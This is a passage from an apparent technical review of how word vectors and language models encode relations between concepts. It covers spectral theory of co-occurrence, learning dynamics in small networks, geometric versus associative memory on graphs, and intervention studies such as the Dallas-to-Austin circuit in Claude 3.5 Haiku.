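x = (2/π) ( sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − … )

The probe only needs to give each wave the right weight. The wave that repeats n times accounts for a share 6/(π²n²) of the variation in x, so the slowest wave, n = 1, accounts for 61 per cent. Each frequency takes up two components, a sine and a cosine. The table shows the best possible R squared as the number of components grows.

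| Components | R squared |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.94 |

The error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of components r. Karkada and colleagues prove that on a two-dimensional map it falls at least as fast as 1/√r, so halving the error takes at most four times as many components. They tested the one-dimensional result on word vectors for the years from 1900 on, fitting the probe to 60 randomly chosen years and testing it on the other 60. The error on the fitted years fell at the predicted rate. The error on the test years jumped when the number of components reached 60, enough to fit the 60 examples perfectly. A penalty on large weights removed the jump.

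This helps explain the dispute over the world map in Llama-2. The components with the largest eigenvalues vary slowly, so they give the rough location of a place, while its exact position within a country depends on many weaker components. That would explain why Barenholtz found a high overall R squared but poor order within countries. It would also make the failure on unseen continents less surprising. A probe fitted to part of the map finds weights that make the waves add up to a straight line there, but nothing keeps the sum straight elsewhere. This is an interpretation that neither Karkada and colleagues nor Barenholtz tested on Llama-2.

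### Why deleting a few entries changes little

The circle survived when Karkada and colleagues erased the months' connections with one another, and the reason lies in the equation for an eigenvector. It makes January's number in a pattern a weighted sum over all the words in the vocabulary:

v(January) = (1/λ) Σ_j M(January, j) v(j)

Erasing the months removes 12 terms from this sum. If thousands of other words carry the same seasonal pattern, the remaining terms give almost the same result.

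Karkada and colleagues turn this into a model with a hidden variable, the time of year t. A word such as "ski" has a season t_i in which it is most common, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at 0 and averages zero over the year. If words depend on one another only through the season, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two words depend only on the difference between their seasons. The symmetry then no longer has to be assumed for the months alone, because it follows for every seasonal word.

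The seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows. Suppose the entries for N seasonal words vary weakly, as 0.1 × cos(difference in season). The once-a-year waves then have an eigenvalue of 0.1 × N/2, which is 5 for 100 words and 500 for 10,000. Erasing the 12 × 12 entries for pairs of months changes each entry by at most 2, and a standard theorem limits the resulting change in any eigenvalue to √(144 × 2²) = 24. A change that large could destroy the pattern among 100 words but not among 10,000. The eigenvectors also stay nearly the same if the gaps between eigenvalues are much larger than the change. This guarantee covers only a fixed number of top patterns, so it doesn't apply to vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table.

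Korchinski and colleagues give the same kind of argument for analogies. Deleting every pair that differs only in gender, such as king and queen, removes one entry per word. In a vocabulary of N words, the deletion's overall size grows no faster than √N, while the eigenvalue for gender grows as N. With 4,096 words, these are 64 and 4,096, apart from constant factors. When the researchers set the entries for related pairs to zero in the Wikipedia table, accuracy on analogies fell very little.

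Chiang and colleagues found a much larger loss for the full list of capitals, about a third of the original accuracy. The guarantee applies in the limit of a very large vocabulary in which many words share an attribute. The theory therefore explains why links can survive deletion, but it doesn't predict the loss for a particular pair.

A real vocabulary contains both seasons and attributes such as gender. Karkada and colleagues modeled the two together, assuming that they affect co-occurrence independently. The PMI then splits into a seasonal part and an attribute part, which lie in perpendicular directions, so the circle and the parallelograms can both appear in the same vectors.

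### Trees of concepts

Many concepts belong to nested categories. For example, an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (May 2026), Nava and Wyart extended the method to such hierarchies. They took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words that records these "is a" relations, and measured the distance between two words as the number of steps between them on the tree these relations form. On average, co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with distance.

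One of their examples has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, then "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Their fitted formula for M is 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × steps), or 0.57 for neighbours such as bird and animal, 0.17 for bird and fish, and 0.01 for bird and flower. Applying it to the seven words gives these largest eigenvalues:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
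|---|---|
| All seven words on the same side | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |

The broad division comes before the fine ones because more words contribute to it. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any regular tree with two branches at each point, as long as co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. The patterns separate because the two branches below any word are interchangeable. For example, "flower" and "tree" are equally far from "animal", so their contributions cancel in a pattern that gives them opposite values.

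To test the theory more widely, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet and compared the top eigenvectors of the real vectors with the calculated ones. They matched much better than for shuffled words, both in word2vec-style vectors and in the output vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens, but beating shuffled words is a modest standard. They also excluded words with more than one meaning among the candidates and words that Gemma doesn't store as single tokens.

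Park and colleagues had argued earlier that a hierarchy should have a particular geometry because that geometry is useful. Changing "bird" to "fish" shouldn't affect whether the model's output is about an animal, so the difference between a category and its parent should be perpendicular to the parent's vector. Nava and Wyart found that vectors calculated from co-occurrence alone have nearly the same property, so perpendicular vectors are not good evidence of a special mechanism for categories. The finding doesn't rule out such a mechanism, or show whether the model uses the arrangement.

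The theory of trees also makes evidence for the theory of maps harder to interpret. A tree that groups cities into countries and countries into continents would produce components that separate continents first and countries later. Plotted on a map, these components would look much like slow waves. We therefore may not be able to tell from the top few components whether a model arranges places by distance or by region. Country labels created the same ambiguity for Gurnee and Tegmark's probe.

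### From word vectors to language models

All of these proofs concern vectors that depend only on how often pairs of words occur together. A language model also learns from word order and longer stretches of text, and its representations depend on context. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a setting closer to language models, a simplified form of next-token prediction in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. The simplification leaves out most of what the layers of a real model do.

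The same shapes appear in real models. Karkada and colleagues found both the circle of months and the curve of years in Gemma 2 2B. They suggest that co-occurrence shapes the model's vectors because language models learn simple statistics before complex ones. Because the model was not retrained on altered text, co-occurrence is only a plausible cause of this match. Some of Gemma's patterns also have other origins. The model processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar representations despite being a century apart.

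The word "May" is the clearest example of what the theory leaves out. Its static vector represents both the month and the verb, which pulls it away from the circle. The same distortion appears in Gemma when the prompt is only "May", and it remains through all the layers. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer, and the months come closer to a circle. The model evidently uses the context to separate the two senses, but Karkada and colleagues have no theory of how it does so.

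Even for word2vec, the explanation assumes facts about text that it doesn't derive. Korchinski and colleagues assume that words have attributes, Karkada and colleagues that co-occurrence depends on distance, and Nava and Wyart that co-occurrence follows WordNet's categories. They can check these assumptions against Wikipedia, and the theory then gives the shape of the vectors. But researchers have to supply the months, the map or the category tree first. They can't yet use the theory to predict, from raw text alone, all the links that a network will learn.

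## Networks trained on small artificial data sets

Researchers choose the structure of an artificial data set, so they can check throughout training how closely a network's vectors reflect it. In these experiments, links between concepts can appear early in training and fade later. Networks can also arrange their vectors by indirect connections between concepts even when storing a plain list of facts would work equally well for the task, and nobody has fully explained why.

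### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a network that learns the properties of animals and plants. The input names an item, such as a canary, and the network must output its properties, such as "can fly". As with Hinton's family trees, the training supplies the right answers but no categories.

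The network uses only linear functions. One table of weights turns the item x into a hidden vector, h = W₁x, and a second turns that vector into predicted properties, W₂h. A single table could compute the same result, but two tables learn differently because training multiplies the correction to each table by the other table. Learning is therefore slow while the weights in both tables are small, and speeds up as they grow.

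The following data set slightly extends an example from the paper:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A singular value decomposition splits such a table into patterns, much as eigenvectors split a table of word pairs. Each pattern has a number v for every item, a number u for every property and a strength s, called its singular value. Multiplying the three and adding up the results over all patterns gives back the original table. This one has four patterns:

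| Pattern | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items alike | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

Saxe and colleagues assumed small random starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. They showed that the network then learns each pattern independently, and that its strength in the network at time t is

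a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the pattern's strength at the start and τ sets the unit of time. While a is small, it grows in proportion to e^(2st/τ), so a pattern with a larger s grows faster. The curve stays near 0 for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s. With a₀ = 0.001, the pattern shared by all items reaches half its final strength at 1.5τ, the one separating animals from plants at 2.2τ, and the two fine distinctions at 3.5τ. In a network with one table, a(t) is roughly s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so all patterns take about the same time to reach half their final strength.

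Apart from a rotation, the hidden vector for item i has one entry, √a(t) · v(i), for each pattern. This matches the formula for word vectors, except that a(t), the strength learned so far, replaces the eigenvalue. The vectors for the four items therefore start out together, then split into animals and plants, and finally each separates from its partner. Saxe and colleagues derived this sequence, which had appeared earlier in a simulation of a more complex, non-linear network.

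As in the category trees from WordNet, the broad distinction comes first because more items contribute to it. But if the groups at an intermediate level, such as birds and fish, are very unlike each other, the distinction between them can have a larger singular value than the broad one, and the network learns it first.

### Salmon that fly

The same equations predict temporary mistakes, such as predicting that a salmon can fly. Three patterns contribute to this prediction. Once fully learned, the pattern shared by all items contributes 0.25, because one item in four flies. The pattern that separates animals from plants adds another 0.25, because the only item that flies is an animal. The pattern that separates the canary from the salmon contributes −0.5, which brings the total to the correct value of 0. The network learns this last pattern late, so the total rises above 0 before falling back.

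| Time | Share learned: animals against plants | Share learned: canary against salmon | Prediction that a canary flies | Prediction that a salmon flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 2% | 1% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2τ | 37% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2.6τ | 82% | 15% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 3.5τ | 99% | 52% | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

No training example lists flying as a property of salmon, yet the prediction that salmon fly rises to 0.38 before it falls. The single-table network never makes this mistake. Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations and compare them to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. The mistake arises because training reduces the total error over all items and properties as fast as possible, even if a few predictions get worse for a time.

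They also calculated when a network will find a category at all. Suppose that a category's properties occur with probability p in its members and with probability q elsewhere. If the category has K₁ items out of N₁ and K₂ properties out of N₂, its coherence is

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

If a category's coherence, C, is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor in C is 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can find it, but one of 30 items and 30 properties has a coherence of 0.71, so the network misses it entirely.

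This explanation is unusually complete because it predicts which links form, in what order and how fast. But it applies to a network without non-linear functions that receives a list of properties for each item. A language model gets no such list, and the answers it trains on may hardly overlap.

### Structure that appears and fades

A long stretch of text almost never occurs twice, so most long contexts in the training data have exactly one next token. Researchers call the label for such a context one-hot because it gives that token a 1 and every other token a 0. Two contexts with similar meanings may be followed by different tokens and so have different labels. The theory of neural collapse predicts that, if all labels are equally common, a network trained for long enough gives all inputs with the same label the same vector and spaces the vectors for different labels equally far apart.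 With eight labels, the vectors for any two would have a cosine similarity of −1/7, whatever the labels mean.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested how this prediction fits with the structure evident in language models. Their simplest data set has 800 inputs of three tokens each, a unique number followed by a colour and a shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The label for this input is "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight labels, and each colour and shape comes in three variants. Nothing in the labels marks a red circle as more closely related to a red square than to a blue star.

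They trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, and compared the similarities among the final-layer vectors with two predictions. The first was based on how many colours and shapes two inputs share, and the second only on whether their labels were the same. After 30 passes through the data, the similarities largely matched the first prediction, and for some models the correlation was close to 1. By 10,000 passes, that structure had weakened and the vectors were closer to the equal spacing that neural collapse predicts. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so a shortage of capacity doesn't explain the early structure.

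The network learns which labels are related from the input tokens. The token "dark red" appears with circles, squares, triangles and stars, so training adjusts its vector for all the red labels. Zhao and colleagues studied this in a simpler network that adds up the vectors of the input tokens and scales the sum to length 1. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the starting weights, the first training step moves the similarities between labels towards the pattern of shared colours and shapes. They also proved that the labels are equally spaced if training reaches a best possible solution. Without the scaling, the vectors keep the semantic arrangement, so the later collapse into equal spacing depends on details of the network.

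Two more elaborate artificial languages gave similar results. In one, the categories of the subject and verb determined the category of the object, and some categories were much more common than others. In the other, the relevant word depended on the sentence's nested structure. Here the semantic structure peaked later and never vanished completely, particularly in networks with short vectors.

Networks in these experiments saw the same examples thousands of times, whereas a language model sees most of its text once or a few times. A language model might therefore stay in the early stage, but Zhao and colleagues haven't tested this. Text also contains many short contexts that recur, followed by different words, and nobody knows how much of a language model's structure comes from them.

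### Two ways to store a fact

Unlike the colours and shapes, many facts, such as which capital belongs to which country, form no pattern that a network can discover. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways networks might store such facts.

In an associative memory, each item u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), nearly perpendicular to all the others. A separate table of weights, W, records which items occurred together:

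score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), with W = the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all stored pairs

The score is high for the stored pairs and close to 0 for the rest. The vectors are only keys to the table, and examining them would reveal nothing about the facts.

A geometric memory needs no separate table, because the arrangement of the vectors stores the facts:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Suppose a network has to store two direct train connections, Paris–Lyon and Lyon–Marseille. The table of connections has a 1 for each of these pairs and a 0 for Paris–Marseille. The table's strongest positive pattern gives Paris, Lyon and Marseille the numbers 0.5, 0.71 and 0.5, with an eigenvalue of 1.41. A network that keeps only this pattern stores 0.59 for Paris, 0.84 for Lyon and 0.59 for Marseille.

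| Pair | Score, associative memory | Score, geometric memory |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, Lyon | 1 | 0.50 |
| Lyon, Marseille | 1 | 0.50 |
| Paris, Marseille | 0 | 0.35 |

Paris and Marseille are now similar although they never appeared together, while a station on an unconnected line would still score 0 with both. The scores now capture indirect connections, but they no longer separate them as sharply from direct ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that geometric storage might produce false associations, which they compare to Saxe's illusory correlations. It might also make single facts harder to edit or delete.

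### Ten thousand arms and one right turn

Noroozizadeh and colleagues built a task to find out which kind of memory networks use. A network that relies on a lookup table should fail it. The task uses a path-star graph, which has a central node, the root, with many separate arms. One version has 10,000 arms of five nodes each, not counting the root, for about 50,000 nodes in all. Every node is a token with an arbitrary name.

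The training data contain two kinds of example:

1. Every connection in the graph, as a pair of neighbouring nodes, in both directions.
2. For 75 per cent of the arms, the name of the last node, followed by the route to it from the root.

The test uses the last nodes of the remaining arms. The training data includes every connection in these arms, but no whole route through any of them.

The first step away from the root is the difficult one, because there are 10,000 possible choices and a random guess has a 0.01 per cent chance of being correct. After that, each node has only one neighbour further out. Before outputting anything, a network with a lookup table would have to find the last node's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on back to the start of the arm. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the difficulty of learning such a chain grows exponentially with its length,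 because a partly correct chain doesn't reduce the error, so training can't build the chain up step by step. They present this as an intuition supported by related results and don't prove it for their own task.

In earlier work by Bachmann and Nagarajan, networks received a new path-star graph in each prompt and did no better than chance, even on very small graphs. When the graph was stored in the weights instead, a 12-layer transformer got up to 100 per cent of the first steps right on the held-out arms. It succeeded even when the route examples trained it on only the first step. Mamba, a network that doesn't use attention, could also do the task.

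The embedding vectors for an arm's first and last nodes were closer to each other than to those of other arms, even for arms held out from the route examples. The network may therefore find the first node by choosing the root's neighbour whose vector is closest to the last node's, which takes one comparison instead of a chain of lookups.

As a check, Noroozizadeh and colleagues fixed the embeddings at their random starting values, so that training could change only the other weights. The network failed at the task even after 50,000 passes. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the embeddings matters, though it doesn't prove that no network could chain lookups.

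On the large graphs, the network succeeded only with the connections in both directions, as the reversal curse would suggest, and it learned faster with a few empty tokens before its answer. In a harder version, where the arms branched at every node, transformers still beat chance, but they did much worse when the test routes shared no part with the training routes.

### Four explanations that fall short

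The network could also have stored the connections in a lookup table, so it is unclear why it arranges its vectors at all. Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered four explanations and found evidence against each.

Networks trained only on single connections, with no routes, also grouped nodes by arm, so the route examples were not necessary for the grouping. One such network, then trained briefly on the first steps of routes, reached high accuracy on unseen arms, but the accuracy soon collapsed with further training. On much smaller graphs, including a ring of 15 nodes and a four-by-four grid, networks trained only on neighbouring pairs also arranged the nodes in a recognisable version of the whole graph.

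A second possible explanation, that the network has no room for a lookup table, doesn't seem to fit the evidence. According to a theoretical result by Nichani and colleagues, vectors of m numbers and about m² adjustable weights can store roughly m² associations. The transformer used 384 numbers per node, which gives room for about 147,000 associations, more than the 100,000 needed for 50,000 connections in both directions. In a more direct test on the small graphs, a network with fixed embeddings and a single trained layer between them memorised every connection as a lookup table. When the same network could also adjust its embeddings, it produced a geometry, even without weight decay and dropout, two common techniques that discourage memorising.

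The experiments suggest that training finds lookup storage more easily than a geometry. In wide networks with fixed embeddings, a lookup table formed in 2 training steps, while a geometry took about 100 steps in one experiment and about 200 in others. The conditions were not identical, because the lookup table formed at a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for a geometry to form, and the geometry appeared at rates of 0.01 and below. Still, the difference is large, and other researchers have reported that networks fit individual facts well before they can combine them.

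The last explanation is that training favours the shorter description. A general rule is far shorter than a list of cases when the data has many regularities, but these graphs have hardly any more connections than nodes, so a list is short too. Listing each node's neighbour in one direction around a ring of 15 nodes takes 15 × log₂ 15, or about 59 bits. Giving each node a position on a plane, with an average of 7.5 distinguishable values along each axis, takes 2 × 15 × log₂ 7.5, or about 87 bits. Listing neighbours in both directions takes about 117 bits, which would favour the geometry slightly. However, a geometry also appeared on small graphs when the training data gave each connection in only one direction. The two kinds of memory also need weights of similar size.

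These results show that none of the four pressures is necessary, at least in its simple form. But networks don't always form a geometry. On the ring, a network with large random starting embeddings and a low learning rate stored the connections purely as a lookup table. Smaller starting values, a higher learning rate, weight decay and dropout all pushed it towards a geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler measure of simplicity might explain the preference for a geometry.

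### What a two-layer network explains

To learn more about the geometry itself, they studied a network with nothing except an embedding table, which it uses for both input and output. It resembles Node2Vec, a method for turning graphs into vectors. Its score for two nodes is the product of their vectors, so it has no table W in which to store a lookup. The network turns these scores into probabilities for the next node. If V holds all the embeddings, each training step changes them by

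ΔV = η C V, with C = (T − P) + (T − P)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, T holds the true probabilities of moving from each node to each other node, and P holds the network's predictions. Training continues until C V is 0.

On a ring, the eigenvectors of C are waves, as they were for the months of the year. Noroozizadeh and colleagues assume that the embeddings start out nearly perpendicular and long enough for the network to predict that each node follows itself. The wave that goes through k cycles around a ring of 15 nodes then has an eigenvalue of 2 cos(2πk/15) − 2:

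| Cycles around the ring | Initial eigenvalue of C |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.66 |
| 7 | −3.96 |

A negative eigenvalue means that training shrinks the wave, and the fastest wave initially shrinks about 23 times as fast as the slowest. As the fast waves disappear from the embeddings, neighbouring nodes become more similar and the predictions improve. The eigenvalues of the slow waves then rise to 0, so these waves stop shrinking. On the ring, only the two slowest waves remain, a sine and a cosine, which place the nodes on a circle.

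This preference for a few slow patterns is called a spectral bias. In the earlier explanation of the months' circle, the vectors were so short that they had room only for the slow waves. Here each node has 100 numbers, more than enough for every wave on the ring, but the fast waves still disappear. The reason seems to be the measure of error. In Saxe's network, which minimises squared errors, every pattern eventually reaches its full strength, so the broad ones dominate only while training is incomplete.

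The explanation has gaps even for this small network. It relies on the waves remaining eigenvectors throughout training, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed but couldn't prove. Very long training may also make all the vectors alike, so training might have to stop before then.

The more important gap is in explaining deeper networks. A two-layer network without a table W can use only one of the two kinds of memory, so its behaviour can't explain why a transformer, which can use either, ends up with a geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave this question open. The transformer's arrangement is also less tidy than the two-layer network's, and they conjecture that the transformer combines the same spectral bias with some lookup storage. They don't yet know how to separate the two in a given deep network.

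### When neighbours lie far apart

Deeper networks sometimes produce a zigzag, in which directly connected nodes lie far apart and nodes two steps apart lie close together. The train connections show how this can happen. Their table has a second pattern, with 0.5 for Paris, −0.71 for Lyon and 0.5 for Marseille, and an eigenvalue of −1.41. Adding it to the first pattern reproduces the table exactly. The score for Paris and Lyon rises from 0.5 to 1, and the score for Paris and Marseille falls from 0.35 to 0. The high scores that the first pattern gives each station with itself also fall to 0.

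The two-layer network can't use patterns with negative eigenvalues, but a network with a layer in between or separate input and output tables can. When the researchers added pairs that linked each node to itself, the network needed these patterns less and the zigzag mostly disappeared. Two related items can therefore have a low cosine similarity even when the network has linked them.

### From graphs to language

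Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is far from clear whether their results extend to natural language, where facts are worded in many ways and names often consist of several tokens. They also used fairly small networks trained from scratch. Their strongest result is that a network can build an arrangement from isolated facts even when the data contain no redundancy to compress, so compression can't be the whole explanation for such arrangements. But real text contains a great deal of redundancy, and the links between its words may still come mainly from that.

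Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the reverse of the order in *Structure Before Collapse*, where the structure appears first and then fades. Zhao and colleagues measured final-layer vectors for whole inputs with a single correct label, while Noroozizadeh and colleagues mainly measured embeddings of nodes. Two nodes on either side of a third share it as a neighbour, and such shared neighbours may keep the geometry in place, but neither group tested this. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2026 workshop paper by Behnia and Thrampoulidis on how this kind of training shapes the representations of ring-shaped graphs, which bears directly on the two-layer problem.

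### The same skull, drawn two ways

These experiments all test what internal arrangement a given kind of training produces. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the arrangement can differ between networks that do exactly the same thing. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running a network on every position produces the whole picture, and also a picture of what each of the network's units computes.

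One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15. The program randomly changed the networks behind the chosen images, altering weights and adding units and connections. This process produced a picture of a skull, which nobody had set out to make. For the other network, Kumar and colleagues took the same structure in layered form, gave it random weights and trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce the same picture.

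The two pictures look identical, but the units inside the networks are very different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull don't become symmetrical until the output layer, and many units show irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could widen the mouth or close one eye, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning.

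Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one thing, such as the shape of a half-skull, in several unconnected ways, and entangled because changing one feature also disturbs others. The researchers suggest that large language models may have the same problem, which would make it harder for the models to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases.

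They raise several objections to this suggestion in their own paper. The skull is a toy example, and they describe the analogy with language models as rough. The trained network might also contain tidy features along directions that don't match individual units, just as rotating the four word vectors would hide their pattern. To check, they examined principal components and changed the weights in random directions, and the trained network still looked disorganised. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results, as did networks with a more common type of unit.

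The networks being compared also differed in more than their training method. People kept the Picbreeder images they found interesting, generation after generation, which favours networks in which small changes produce meaningful new pictures. The trained network had to match one finished picture, and nothing rewarded it for being easy to vary. A language model trains on an enormous variety of text, which might reward shared, reusable features much more than a single image does.

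There is little direct evidence from language models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that the model didn't use one general method of addition, though six trials with an old model can't show how common the problem is. The researchers acknowledge that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the fractured organisation could remain even when the errors disappear.

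If so, correct answers can't show how a network represents what it has learned. The skull networks give the same output for every possible input, and their outputs differ only when someone changes their weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still disagree under intervention. Two models could likewise store the link between Paris and France quite differently while giving the same answers about both.

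## Tests of which links a model uses

A probe can detect properties that a network never uses, so researchers also change the network's vectors while it is running. These interventions have confirmed that a language model can link Dallas to Austin, the capital of Texas, by first identifying Texas as the state Dallas is in. They have also shown that a model can represent the months as points arranged in a circle but still do calendar arithmetic with ordinary numbers.

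### What an intervention can show

A model might represent Paris as the vector (2, 1), France as (2, −1), Rome as (−2, 1) and Italy as (−2, −1), with a next layer that outputs "French" if the first number is positive and "Italian" if it is negative. A probe can perfectly distinguish capitals from countries using the second number, but changing that number has no effect on the output. Changing the first number of Paris from 2 to −2 changes the output from "French" to "Italian".

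In a real network, researchers can remove a signal by setting it to zero or to its average (ablation), push a vector in a chosen direction (steering), or copy in numbers that the same network computed for a different input (patching). A network often has several routes to the same answer, so removing one may change little even if the network normally uses it. A large change can also move a vector to a region that no real input reaches. An intervention is most convincing when it produces a specific new answer that the researchers predicted, such as "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", because damage that merely stopped the model from answering "Austin" would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento".

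### From Dallas to Austin

Single neurons are usually a poor place to intervene, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that each neuron serves many concepts. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites a vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

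x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the directions d and the amounts z, which can't be negative, to reduce

‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ × (the number of zᵢ above 0)

or a smoother version of this. The penalty λ keeps most of the amounts at 0. Each direction with its amount is a feature, and people label it by looking at the texts in which its amount is high.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a related tool to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. They investigated in four steps:

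1. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, the parts that process each token's vector separately. The substitute has 30 million features and reproduces the output of these layers approximately.
2. They ran the prompt and traced which active features raised or lowered other features and the final word.
3. They dropped the connections that contributed little and grouped features with related meanings by hand.
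4. They changed these groups of features in the original model and compared the effects with the traced connections.

The tracing suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, that features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital, and that together these lead to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

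The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with other places also changed the answer, but the features for places that weren't American states sometimes had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a question about states.

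The swap is strong evidence that the model uses the link between Dallas and Texas for this question, but it doesn't show that this is the only route. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from the Dallas features to Austin, so a shortcut that bypasses Texas contributes to the answer along with the two-step route. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, reports that models sometimes take shortcuts in reasoning questions even when they could have recalled the facts they needed. Strengthening the recall improved the models' reasoning.

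Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases a biased sample because they are successes, and even in these cases the method captures only a small part of what the model does. Some of the agreement between tracing and test is also automatic, because their interventions hold early features at chosen values, so the effects on those features have to match the prediction. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers, such as the change to Sacramento.

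The method also took the attention patterns as given, which determine how information moves from one token to another. It could trace what the model did with "Dallas" at the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to that word. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an account of attention.

### How a model assembles a fact

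Before the Dallas study, Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced how models answer simpler questions with one named subject, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answered by "Apple"), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They blocked attention between chosen tokens at chosen layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking lowered that probability at two points, first where information from the relation words, "is owned by", reached the end of the sentence, and then in later layers, where information from the subject reached it.

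This suggested a three-stage process. The early MLP layers add many facts about Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name, before the model has processed the question. The relation then reaches the vector at the end of the sentence. Finally, attention heads extract the fact that fits the relation. Sometimes the heads' own weights contain the pairing of subject and answer, so the vector for Beats Music doesn't have to contain every fact about it.

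This account helps explain why a probe on the last token of a place name can find the place's location. The model collects information about the subject at that token whether or not it is needed to complete the sentence, so a probe will find much that the model doesn't use for its current answer.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that several separate mechanisms contribute to the same answer. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", some parts of the model raise the scores of words associated with the Colosseum, such as Rome and Italy. Others raise the scores of country names in general. If each mechanism adds 2 to the scores it raises, Italy gets 4, while Rome and France get 2 each. A word's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so Italy is about 7 times as likely as either, although neither mechanism alone singles it out.

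Models may differ in how they recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated tests of this kind on several families of models. In the Qwen family, the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall than the MLP layers.

### One matrix for each relation

If the subject's vector already contains the answer, the last stage might be simple. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map can stand in for everything the model does between the subject's vector s and the vector o from which it predicts the answer:

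o ≈ β W s + b

Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b, and β is a scaling factor. Paccanaro and Hinton had also given each relation a matrix, but they trained theirs. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the finished model by measuring how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, then averaging over a few example subjects. They applied the map to other subjects and counted how often its top answer matched the model's, a measure they call faithfulness.

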